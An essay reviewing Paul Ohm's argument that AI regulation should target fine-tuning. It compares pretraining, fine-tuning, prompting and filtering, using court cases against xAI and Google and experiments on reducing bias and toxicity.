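# Paul Ohm's "Focusing on Fine-Tuning" and the four stages at which generative AI can be shaped

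## The essay and the four stages it describes

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material in response to a request. Its makers and users can influence the output at different moments and by different means. *Focusing on Fine-Tuning* (Ohm, 2024), an essay for readers trained in law, sorts those means into four stages: pretraining, fine-tuning, in-context learning, and the filtering of inputs and outputs. It advises that law should usually aim at fine-tuning. The essay appeared in the spring 2024 volume of the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review* (volume 25, pages 214–240).

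Paul Ohm is a law professor at Georgetown University in Washington with a background in computing. According to his Georgetown Law biography, he holds Yale degrees in computer science and electrical engineering and helped run the computer networks of Yale and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He worked for several years as a programmer and network administrator before law school, according to Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado. He later prosecuted computer crime at the US Department of Justice, and he now teaches law students to program in Python. Before his 2024 essay, he had co-written *Playing with the Data* (Lehr and Ohm, 2017), which set out what legal scholars should learn about machine learning.

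The essay came out of a Columbia symposium on accountability and liability in generative AI, held on 17 November 2023 (Copyright Alliance event notice, *Columbia University Symposium on Accountability and Liability in Generative AI*). Timothy Wu, a Columbia law professor, was the commentator at Ohm's session (recording, Ohm 2023).

### What happens at each stage

Ohm asks the same five questions about each stage: when it happens, what it can achieve, what it costs, who can do it, and what it produces. His answers are condensed below, with the costs he gave in early 2024.

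| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | In-context learning | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | First | After pretraining, repeatedly | During use, repeatedly | After pretraining or fine-tuning, as part of a deployed product |
| Aim | General capabilities | Useful, tailored, aligned outputs | Better outputs | Fewer harmful inputs and outputs |
| Cost | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, or more | From a few dollars to millions | Negligible | Varies widely |
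| Who | The richest technology companies and countries | Anyone with access to a pretrained model, data and some know-how | Any user | Whoever deploys the model |
| Product | A base model | A new version of the model | One set of outputs | No change to the model |

Pretraining begins with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. For a language model the training material is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The standard objective, as Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes it, is to minimise next-token cross-entropy. For a text of T tokens that quantity is

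−(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens),

which is an average penalty for poor predictions. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of one half, the penalty for that token is about 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights, over and over, in whatever direction lowers the average.

The result is a base model, also often called a foundation model, which writes fluently but only continues text. In an explainer on fine-tuning, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which may respond to "What is the capital of France?" by adding "(2 points)", because such questions often appear in exam papers. Base models also reproduce the uglier contents of the internet. Ohm reports that the base version of GPT-4 would write racist speech and instructions for building bioweapons.

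Few organisations can afford this stage. Training GPT-3 took about 570 gigabytes of text and 3.14 × 10²³ computer operations, at an estimated compute cost of roughly $5 million. For GPT-4, Ohm had only estimates and rumours, which suggested about a petabyte of data and a cost of more than $100 million. He adds that companies risk lawsuits over the data. They therefore seldom repeat this stage on an existing model and instead wait until they can replace it with a larger one.

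The expense is worthwhile because of transfer learning, which means training a model for one task and reusing what it learned for others. A network that already represents English in detail needs little further training to become a chatbot or a translator. This further training, called fine-tuning, continues adjusting the weights from pretraining and comes in two main styles.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as a request followed by a good answer, and train the model to predict that text. The objective is still next-token prediction, as CSET points out, and only the text is different. This keeps the method simple, but somebody has to write or select all the examples, and the model will imitate their mistakes too. The standard procedure also gives developers no way to mark an output as especially bad.

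In reinforcement learning from feedback, the model generates two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores answers. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score, so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Developers then adjust the original model's weights so that its answers score higher. Ranking two answers takes less labour than writing one, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. Another language model can also rank the answers by following written instructions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used this method in a procedure it calls Constitutional AI.

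Ohm says the difference between the two styles has very important policy implications and could fill its own essay, but he does not discuss it further. That is a pity, because an outsider would have to demand a set of example texts from a company that used one style and the instructions to its judges from a company that used the other.

Either style produces a complete new set of weights, which its owner can deploy, pass on or fine-tune again. Ohm pictures a family tree of parent, child and grandchild models. Fine-tuning mainly requires access to the model, which the original developer controls. OpenAI let any account holder fine-tune GPT-3.5 for a fee. Meta had released LLaMA and LLaMA 2 as open-weight models, so anyone could download, run and fine-tune them. A person or company that fine-tunes someone else's model is a downstream modifier.

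In-context learning steers a model through its prompt, the text it is given at the time of use, without changing its weights. The prompt might include clearer instructions, a few worked examples, or the phrase "let's think step by step", which improves answers to mathematical word problems. This requires no computation beyond processing the prompt, and a beginner can learn the basics in minutes. Ohm sees two limits. The effect ends with the session and reaches no other user. The prompt also has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, which he puts at 8,000 tokens for the standard GPT-4 and roughly 100,000 for Claude. He observes that the United States Code would not fit into GPT-4's window, but that one could fine-tune a model on it.

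Input and output filters are software around the model. An input filter can catch a question about building a bioweapon and return a refusal before the text reaches the model. An output filter can catch the answer, whatever the question was. Many filters contain their own machine learning model, so their cost ranges from trivial to very high. Unlike an ordinary prompt, filters apply to every user and every session. But only the party that controls the surrounding system can install them, and anyone who extracts the model's weights gets the model without the filters.

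### What fine-tuning costs

Much of Ohm's argument depends on the price gap between pretraining and fine-tuning, which he illustrates with an example. In January 2024 OpenAI charged $0.008 per 1,000 tokens to fine-tune GPT-3.5. Ohm imagines 10,000 example sentences of 100 tokens each, or a million tokens in total, which would cost $8 for a single pass through the data. OpenAI's illustration, which Ohm quotes in a footnote, assumes three passes ($2.40 for 100,000 tokens), and at that rate his dataset would cost $24.

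This is about 1/200,000 of the $5 million estimated for GPT-3's compute. The comparison is rough because it uses a retail price for one model and an outside estimate for its predecessor, but no reasonable correction would close a gap that large.

The $24 does not include the cost of producing the examples. If an expert had to write or check each one, at a hypothetical $5 of labour per example, the 10,000 examples would cost $50,000, about 2,000 times the charge for training on them. Ohm makes this point without figures. Pretraining can use enormous quantities of messy text, while fine-tuning usually needs clean, labelled data, and specialists in bioweapons or election misinformation charge a lot to label it. He says the data for fine-tuning can cost as much as pretraining, or more.

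How much cheaper fine-tuning is than pretraining depends on the job. At $5 per example, it would take a million examples to match the compute bill for GPT-3. A large developer preparing a flagship model might well spend that much, and Ohm says that OpenAI put millions of dollars and many months into fine-tuning GPT-4 to suppress dangerous outputs. A narrow correction can cost far less. Ohm cites research in which as few as ten new examples, which would cost $50 at the same rate, profoundly altered a model's behaviour.

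### Two choices of definition

The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning is partly a matter of convention. Ohm uses "pretraining" only for the steps that create the base model and calls all later training fine-tuning, though he acknowledges that others would count some of those later steps as pretraining. His definition of fine-tuning covers the three meanings that Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) identify in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*: updating all of a model's weights, updating some layers while freezing the rest, and training small add-on modules called adapters.

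Developers now often say "post-training" for what Ohm calls fine-tuning, but that term is used no more consistently. Afdideh and colleagues catalogue 48 post-training techniques, including prompting, which Ohm treats as a separate stage, but not output filters.

Ohm's other choice concerns alignment, the effort to bring a model's behaviour into accord with human values. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a long article on copyright, gave alignment a place of its own in what they call the generative-AI supply chain. The chain has eight stages:

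1. People create works such as books, pictures and software.
2. Someone converts the works into digital data.
3. Someone compiles the data into training datasets.
4. A developer trains the base model.
5. The developer, or someone else, fine-tunes it.
6. A company deploys the model inside a service.
7. Users prompt the service to generate outputs.
8. Developers align the model and the system around it, using ratings of prompts and outputs.

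Alignment comes last on the list, though developers do it both before and after deployment. Ohm cites this scheme but departs from it by treating alignment as a goal, which developers very often pursue through fine-tuning.

Lee and colleagues want to find every choice that has consequences for copyright, so they list the making of the works and the compiling of the dataset as separate stages. Ohm wants to know where an outsider can exert pressure, and he treats the data work as part of pretraining. He also treats alignment as a goal rather than a stage. A developer can try to make a model less racist by selecting the pretraining data, fine-tuning, giving a standing instruction or adding a filter, and Ohm's terms leave open which method works best. If he had defined fine-tuning as the alignment stage, his advice to concentrate on it would have been close to true by definition.

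### How the scheme has aged

Ohm worried that he might be describing a technology that would soon be obsolete. He thought it highly unlikely that anything would replace the pairing of pretraining and fine-tuning in less than a year, and equally unlikely that people would still be using exactly these terms in twenty. He suggested that his account would need to hold for at least two years to be useful to lawmakers, roughly the time he said the European Union needed to enact its AI Act. Three years would have been a better estimate, since the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024.

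Some of Ohm's historical support for the forecast is shaky. He calls the distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning "a relatively recent innovation". A page later he writes that recurrent neural networks, long short-term memory networks and transformers, three successive designs for language models, all relied on "the same stable base" of pretraining and fine-tuning. But recurrent networks were the state of the art ten years before the essay, so it is hard to see how a recent innovation was already their stable base. Ohm also describes the older approaches as producing models that could serve only one purpose. There were exceptions, such as ULMFiT, a 2018 language system that fine-tuned a pretrained long short-term memory network, but transformers were already taking over by then. The pattern of pretraining and fine-tuning has probably survived one change of design, fewer than Ohm's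 account implies.

His economic argument is better. Pretraining costs so much that its owner wants to reuse the result many times, and fine-tuning makes each reuse cheap. That incentive does not depend on the design of the network, and so far it has held. His forecast has already held for longer than the minimum he gave. About two and a half years after Ohm looked up his prices, Lin still describes language models as made by next-token training on a huge corpus, followed by instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, or both, on the same weights.

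Many of the details have changed, probably most of all in reinforcement learning. The catalogue by Afdideh and colleagues includes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which replaces the human judge with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum comes out right. Developers don't have to pay an expert for each judgment, so they can run this kind of training for far longer, and the main expense shifts from labour to compute. xAI described the reinforcement learning behind its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, as running at the scale of pretraining. Ohm's observation that fine-tuning needs much less compute still holds for a customer's small adjustment, but no longer for everything his definition counts as fine-tuning.

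The distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning has also blurred. In continued pretraining, developers train an existing base model further on next-token prediction, using narrower material such as medical text. Large developers often add a phase like this, called mid-training, before any instruction tuning. Although the method is the same as in pretraining, this work counts as fine-tuning under Ohm's rule because a base model already exists. But if the developer publishes only the later version and calls it the base model, the same work counts as pretraining. Outsiders therefore cannot apply the rule without knowing how the company developed the model.

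Ohm expected context windows to grow, and they soon did. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a window of up to a million tokens. Retrieval has also made the size of the window less of a constraint. A retrieval system searches an outside collection for relevant passages and places only those in the prompt, so a legal assistant can answer from the United States Code without holding all of it in its window or its weights. Lin therefore distinguishes three kinds of memory in a deployed product: what training stored in the weights, what the current context contains, and what the product keeps in external stores.

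Products now also connect models to tools. The surrounding software reads part of the model's output as a command, such as a database query, runs it and puts the result into the next prompt. In Ohm's terms, the result is context, while a restriction on which tools the model may call is more like a filter. Activation steering fits none of the four stages. It alters the signals inside the network while the network is running, without changing the weights or the prompt. Afdideh and colleagues say it can change behaviour substantially with negligible compute.

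The change that matters most for Ohm's argument is in who does the prompting. His main text treats in-context learning as something users do within a single session. In two footnotes, he concedes that deployers do it too, through a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions added to every conversation, and that this comes close to building the instructions into the code. Lin describes system prompts as an ordinary part of what current products add around a model, along with retrieval, tools and filters. Afdideh and colleagues hold that the persistence of a prompt or a retrieved text depends on whether one is describing a single request or a configuration that a company maintains in production. The entries "any user" and "one set of outputs" in Ohm's table fit a single request, but a maintained system prompt reaches every customer of a product and stays until the company rewrites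 it, which it can do without training anything. Ohm set in-context learning aside because its effects seemed too short-lived to be of much use to policymakers, and that reason does not apply to system prompts.

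## Why Ohm wants law to aim at fine-tuning

Ohm arrives at fine-tuning by elimination. He sets aside prompting and filtering, which don't change a model's weights, and then argues that fine-tuning works better than pretraining for most of the changes a lawmaker might want. He dismisses prompting quickly because its effect ends with the session, but he finds filters harder to dismiss.

A filter reaches every user of a product, and Ohm grants that it can be "more demonstrably foolproof" than a change at any other stage. If a court wants a chatbot never to output a certain person's name, a few lines of code can check every answer for the name and block each match, and anybody can test whether the code works. The code would also need to cover nicknames and aliases, and it would still miss a description that identifies the person without the name. Even so, Ohm writes that policy should often focus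 on filters, and that judges may order companies to build or change them.

He then leaves filters out of most of the essay because anyone who copies the model can omit them, whereas changes to the weights are copied with it. That leaves him comparing fine-tuning with pretraining, and it is easier to argue for fine-tuning over pretraining than over filters.

### Fundamental and targeted goals

Ohm decides whether a change belongs in pretraining by asking how deep it goes. Pretraining suits goals as basic as representing human language. Another possible use, in an example he admits is charged, is to address the Chinese government's complaint that Chinese companies' language models lean towards the West and democracy. He suggests that the lean, if it exists, may come from the large share of English text written in the West, and that the remedy might be to pretrain on more Chinese text and less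 English. He considers orders not to defame a particular person or imitate a particular artist far too narrow to justify a new base model.

The Chinese example does not fit well with this scheme. Ohm thinks developers can make a model less racist by fine-tuning it, even though racism also comes from the corpus, and he does not explain why a political slant should be harder to change that way.

Most goals fall somewhere between these extremes, and for them he compares the two stages on three counts, with politeness as his example.

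Ohm's first reason is that fine-tuning takes far less data than pretraining. To make a model polite through pretraining, a developer could search the whole corpus for impolite texts and remove them. At ten seconds a document, one person working nonstop would need more than 300 years to check a billion documents. Ohm estimates that, thanks to transfer learning, fine-tuning might take only a few thousand polite examples and a few thousand impolite ones, labelled as such, and perhaps only a few hundred of each.

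A developer would search the corpus with software, and Ohm's next point is that the software would make errors. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1 per cent of a billion documents are impolite, and that a program catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the polite ones. It would miss a million impolite documents and delete 49.5 million polite ones, more than five for every impolite document it caught.

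Ohm's last point is that developers won't repeat pretraining to fix a model's behavior. They run small experiments beforehand, but the full run takes months and is very expensive. If the model turns out rude, they will have to fix the problem in fine-tuning anyway.

I find the cost of failure the most convincing of these arguments, because it holds no matter how good the search software gets. The data comparison is less fair. It compares deleting bad text from a corpus with adding good and bad examples in fine-tuning, but a developer could also label impolite documents during pretraining, or add polite ones.

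### The C4 word list

To show that searching a corpus goes wrong, Ohm points to the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which many developers have used for pretraining. Raffel and colleagues built it at Google and described how in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They took the April 2019 text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered it with crude rules. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, and deleted any page with a curly bracket, since those usually indicate computer code. They also deleted every page that contained any word from a ready-made list of banned words, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

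The list came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company used it to keep such words out of its autocomplete and recommendations. In an accompanying note, Shutterstock calls the choice of words subjective and invites anyone to add more. By Ohm's count, the list had grown to more than 400 English words, with further lists in over two dozen languages.

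Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the word list. Filtering with the list removed about 8 per cent of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21 per cent of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, against 430 for the rest, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

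The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Of all the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to coincide with deletion. In a sample of 50 deleted documents, they judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. So the list correctly removed most of these pages, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

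Dialect made a larger difference. A program trained on tweets estimated which variety of English each document was in. The word list removed 42 per cent of documents classed as African American English and 32 per cent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2 per cent of those classed as White-aligned. Dodge and colleagues advised against such lists altogether, partly because people can write hateful text without using any listed word.

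Ohm presents C4 as a well-meant attempt to tackle bias at the root, with "worst-of-both-worlds consequences", because much of the offensiveness may remain while the models lose material that later applications need. The evidence about what the list deleted supports him, but his account of the motive is more doubtful. Raffel and colleagues mention offensive language alongside placeholder text and source code, as material unlikely to help with the tasks they were studying, which sounds more like routine data cleaning than an effort against bias. The harm to later models is also an inference, since Dodge and colleagues analysed the dataset but did not train models on the filtered and unfiltered versions to compare them.

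A bigger problem with using C4 as an argument against pretraining in general is that the example mainly shows the weakness of word lists. Shutterstock wrote the list to filter a finished product, where a mistake meant someone missed a search suggestion. Google used the same list to decide which pages a model could learn from. The list would filter medical articles badly at any stage. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes dictionaries of toxic keywords as a popular way to filter pretraining data.

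### What courts and regulators can reach

Ohm also considers the position of regulators. Statutes usually address the effects of finished systems, and when they address design, they stay general. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, requires "data protection by design and by default". A law requiring models to be fair or truthful would give engineers no specific instructions for pretraining. Ohm pictures pretraining and fine-tuning as a funnel. An intervention at the wide end, during pretraining, changes everything the model does, while a judge who intervenes at the narrow end, during fine-tuning, can act "precisely, and surgically", with fewer effects on matters outside the case.

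The point about vague laws also applies to fine-tuning. A duty to be truthful does not specify which examples a company should write or which answers its raters should reward. Ohm replies that law can be more specific about fine-tuning because developers do most of their alignment work at that stage and can repeat it. Being able to repeat fine-tuning does help with timing. A court usually hears a complaint after a product is on the market, when pretraining is long over and fine-tuning is still possible. But at that point the company can also change a filter or a system prompt.

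Ohm advises lawyers to stop assuming that a company can change a model only by retraining it at an unacceptable price. They should expect improvement in small steps, each followed by a test of whether the fix worked and whether it broke something else. He says they can be "relatively hands-off" about pretraining, except for the most fundamental goals.

Ohm admits that regulating pretraining lightly may entrench the few companies able to afford it, and he proposes no remedy. The risk seems real to me, though it depends on what is left unregulated. A government can let companies choose their training data and still police mergers or the terms on which they sell access to their models. A more direct worry is that if the law regulates fine-tuning but leaves the makers of base models alone, some of the burden will fall on small companies that adapt a model they did not build and cannot inspect.

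Ohm drafts no rule in the essay and names no agency to enforce one. He had gone a little further in a talk that February, with slides titled *Regulating Generative AI* (Ohm, 2024). He started from the premise that nobody can ever be certain what risks remain in a foundation model, and that most fixes will be "probabilistic and imperfect". He concluded that licensing models before release was unlikely to strike the right balance. He preferred a continuous cycle of testing, detecting, fixing and testing again, with product recalls like those of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a US agency that deals largely with goods already on sale. He also wanted government auditors, access for academic researchers, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, because companies would not look hard enough on their own.

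A recall is easy to picture for a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers, since the maker can replace the model overnight. But nobody can collect every copy of an open-weight model, and the slides list "the problem with open release of models" without solving it. The slides also go further than the essay by claiming that most problems are better fixed after pretraining. This broader claim leaves room for filters and system prompts, and it is easier to defend.

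### Exceptions and limits

Some complaints are about pretraining. Copyright owners have sued developers, arguing that copying their works to train a model was itself an infringement. Claimants have objected under the GDPR that companies reused personal data for a purpose nobody had consented to. Ohm takes no side, but he accepts that if such a claim succeeds, fine-tuning probably cannot cure the violation. He distinguishes these claims from complaints about particular outputs, such as a picture that copies a protected one, where fine-tuning could help.

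Ohm warns that fine-tuning is unreliable even where it is the right tool. Users will look for ways around each fix and developers will respond, and he expects this to go on for ever. Training a model to stop defaming someone might also make it worse at mathematics, better at translating French, or slightly more racist, and nobody can predict which. He cites a report that ChatGPT's mathematics had deteriorated, along with a reply by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who thought its behaviour had changed but not necessarily got worse. A fix may also fail, either in testing or later, under conditions that nobody tested.

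These warnings are in tension with the funnel. Three pages after praising surgical intervention, Ohm writes that the state of the art "does not permit surgical changes to a single behavior". The two passages are compatible only if he means that fine-tuning is more precise than pretraining, though fine-tuning may still be too imprecise for a judge who wants to change one sentence about one person.

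### From a cheap repair to a legal duty

Most of Ohm's reasons would persuade an engineer choosing a method. But when the law orders a company to do something, outsiders must be able to tell whether the company obeyed and whether obeying did any good. A company could easily obey an order to fine-tune a model on 1,000 polite examples, and doing so might achieve nothing. An order to stop a certain output addresses the harm directly, and the claimant can check compliance by using the product. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends on similar grounds that regulation target uses and impact instead of technical specifications.

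A Dutch case shows how such an order works. Offlimits, a foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI because people were using its Grok chatbot to undress real people in pictures. The Amsterdam District Court (2026) prohibited xAI from generating child sexual abuse imagery, and from generating undressed images of people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It ordered xAI to confirm in writing that it had complied and to specify how, but did not choose the stage at which xAI had to act. The penalty for noncompliance was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

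xAI had told the court that it used input filters, among other safeguards, and also that a guarantee of 100 per cent was technically impossible. Offlimits had nevertheless produced a video of a man undressing three days before the hearing. The judge answered that if the companies really had made such images impossible, as they claimed, they would pay nothing. An order of this kind fits poorly with Ohm's view that fixes are probabilistic. A company that faces a large daily penalty for occasional failures has good reason to restrict the whole feature, whatever the cheapest repair might be.

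I think Ohm's cost argument is most useful in disputes about what a court can reasonably demand. A developer that says it would have to spend $100 million rebuilding its model has a weak excuse if a modest round of fine-tuning would do. A court can reject the excuse on that basis without making fine-tuning compulsory.

His case against filters also depends on who holds the model. The ease of removing a filter matters when the weights are leaked, stolen or published. If the weights never leave the company, customers cannot remove the filter, and Ohm concedes in a footnote that OpenAI is unlikely to let most people use GPT-4 without its surrounding code. The company itself could switch the filter off, but it could equally go back to an earlier set of weights. Users may be able to trick either a filter or a fine-tuned model with unusual wording, and it would take experiments to find out which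 holds up better.

Published weights are a problem for fine-tuning too. Ohm says that schoolchildren with a laptop could fine-tune Meta's LLaMA. If so, they could also train a correction away, or keep using the earlier version. A correction in the weights protects people who download the new version and don't alter it, which a filter on the developer's servers can't do, but it won't stop anyone who wants the old behaviour back.

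### One court order at four stages

Defamation of a named person is Ohm's recurring example of a narrow goal, and courts have since begun to rule on it. In LG Hamburg (2025), a German regional court considered a post in which Grok said that Campact, a campaigning association, relied on state funding and got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any, and xAI offered no evidence. The court forbade xAI to spread the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on its account, but it did not specify how xAI should prevent them. A Munich court also barred Google from repeating false claims that its AI summaries had made about two publishers, according to MLex's *Google found liable for defamatory claims generated by AI Overview in Germany* (2026).

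American law is less settled. Google has to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). American courts have traditionally been reluctant to forbid future speech, even when it is defamatory, and a judge who only awards damages doesn't have to consider the stage at which a model should be changed.

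If xAI had tried to obey the Hamburg order through pretraining, it would have searched its corpus for pages that described Campact as state-funded. It might have found none, because a language model can invent a plausible claim about one association from what it has learned about similar ones. xAI would then have had to train a new base model to resolve a dispute that the court valued at €10,000, so Ohm is right to rule this approach out.

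xAI could write a few hundred questions about Campact's finances, in German and English, and fine-tune the model on correct answers. The training might also correct its answers to paraphrases that nobody had thought of. Testers would need to check that the model had not begun to deny that associations receive public funding when they do. The correction would last only as long as the model. When xAI moved to a new base model, the order would still bind it, and it would have to repeat the training or at least the tests. Ohm counts durability as an advantage of fine-tuning, but developers change models often, and a filter or a standing instruction can survive the change.

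A company could respond to one order within minutes by adding a one-sentence correction to the system prompt. Corrections for ten thousand orders, at 50 tokens each, would add half a million tokens to every conversation, so a company with many orders would do better to store the corrections outside the model and retrieve the right one when a name comes up. With either method, the model might still ignore the correction.

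A filter that blocks every answer containing the word "Campact" would be as close to foolproof as Ohm says, but it would also block the true statement that Campact receives no state money. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a similar problem in late 2024, when users noticed that it stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier falsely described as a convicted criminal. A subtler filter could use a second model to check whether an answer makes the forbidden claim. It would let the true statement through, but it would also make mistakes, so it would lose the reliability that makes the simple filter attractive.

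For a model on xAI's own servers, I would start with a stored correction and a filter for the false claim, and add fine-tuning if the model still made the claim in tests. heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes a test after the order in which Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact. We can't tell from the answer alone whether xAI had changed the weights, the instructions or a filter, or whether Grok had simply found news of the ruling. Campact did not need to know which of these had happened, as long as the false claim stopped.

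If xAI had published the model's weights, fine-tuning would be the only one of these repairs that it could build into them. Other people could still keep running the earlier weights, and because the order binds only xAI, Campact would have to pursue whoever published the claim next.

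## What experiments show about correcting a model during or after pretraining

Ohm ends his essay with a case study of bias, by which he means discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or gender. In his introduction, he had argued that removing biased "garbage" during pretraining "might be the worst of all worlds" and that efforts against bias should concentrate on fine-tuning. By the last page, though, he thinks it is too early to tell which stage is better. He expects a combination to work best, with developers removing some of the worst data before pretraining and fine-tuning the model afterwards. He also reports that language models tend to do better on common tests of ability when developers deal with bias in pretraining, which is some evidence against his thesis.

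Ohm's cautious ending fits his evidence better. He cites all three experiments discussed below, but only one compares the two stages, and it is about labelling photographs.

### Ohm's evidence on bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, fine-tuned image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. One task was detecting bags under the eyes in portraits of celebrities. Women made up 20 per cent of the people with eyebags in the training pictures, and the classifier relied on gender as a cue. Its rate of wrongly labelling people as having eyebags was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. When the researchers raised the women's share to 30 per cent in a fine-tuning set of 1,024 pictures, the gap shrank to 27 points and overall performance stayed the same. At 40 per cent, the gap was 5 points and performance fell slightly.

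They also tested whether better fine-tuning data could make up for worse pretraining data. The task was to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection of photographs. One model had been pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer countries, and another on a collection deliberately gathered from many regions. After fine-tuning on 128 pictures, a tenth of them from Dollar Street, the first model got 8.4 per cent right and the second 13.1 per cent. The researchers then doubled Dollar Street's share of the 128 pictures, and the ImageNet model reached 21.7 per cent. Including about 13 more Dollar Street pictures therefore improved its accuracy more than the better pretraining set had improved the second model's.

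This finding supports Ohm's argument, but only for a program that picks from a fixed set of labels. A chatbot can express a stereotype in countless ways, and Wang and Russakovsky warn that stereotypes will probably not carry over from pretraining in the same way as the biases they measured.

For his claim about removing garbage, Ohm cites *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Gira, Zhang and Lee, 2022). The researchers fine-tuned parts of the small, 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 3,680 sentences about gender, professions and other stereotyped subjects. They did not remove anything from a pretraining corpus. After fine-tuning, they gave the model sentences to complete with a stereotype, its opposite or nonsense. On this test, an unbiased model would prefer the stereotype to its opposite half the time.

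The original model preferred the stereotype 61.9 per cent of the time. The best version overall, with only 0.66 per cent of the weights adjusted, preferred it 61.0 per cent of the time, so the training covered about 7 per cent of the distance to an even split. The model improved by more than two points on gender but got a point worse on race. Each pass through the data took nine seconds on a single graphics card, so Gira and colleagues showed that such training takes little computing time, but not that it removes much bias.

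Ohm gets far better support from *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021). The researchers, working at OpenAI, wrote 70 questions on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten on topics that GPT-3 had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer composed the answers, and the researchers checked them against a written statement of the values they wanted. They fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3 on these questions and answers, and for comparison they fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia.

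Human raters, who did not know which model had written each text, judged that the models trained on the 80 answers came closest to the intended values. Those models also had the lowest toxicity scores. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, improved the most, and its scores on most tests of ability stayed within 1 per cent of the original. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the 80, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

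New oddities also appeared. When the largest model completed sentences about Muslims, the most typical word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". The researchers tested only American English, mostly in question-and-answer form.

Solaiman and Dennison suspect the model drew on similar text from its pretraining, and they expect the method to work less well for cultures the corpus hardly covers. If they are right, 80 examples are enough because the model already learned the attitude in pretraining, and fine-tuning only has to get the model to express it.

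Results from developers' own fine-tuning, which uses far more data, support the same conclusion. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared four of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma base models with the versions the companies had tuned to follow instructions. All four tuned versions produced toxic text less often.

### When toxic data helps

Ohm also reports an idea he calls counterintuitive, that the best way to root out bias may be to keep biased data in pretraining so that fine-tuning has a clear target. He cites Chung and colleagues' *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), which is mainly about how performance improves as developers fine-tune larger models on more tasks. A direct test needs several models that differ only in how much objectionable text was in their pretraining data.

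Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the same portion of C4, the corpus that Google had cleaned with the Shutterstock word list. They added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, in steps from 0 to 25 per cent. They then tried several ways to make each model less toxic. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure the toxicity of the models' continuations of prompts from a set called ToxiGen.

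| Correction | C4 only | With 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak activation steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on clean data. After any of the corrections, it was less toxic than the clean-data model. Once 4chan text exceeded about 10 per cent of the training data, adding more started to make the steered models worse again.

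The explanation that Li and colleagues offer is geometric. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal signals. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E(i) = max over all j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|,

where v(i) is the direction of concept i, with length 1. A value near 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and a value near 1 means that it shares one with something else. In a toy network, entanglement fell as the researchers added training data about a concept. A developer who pushes a model away from toxicity then disturbs less of everything else.

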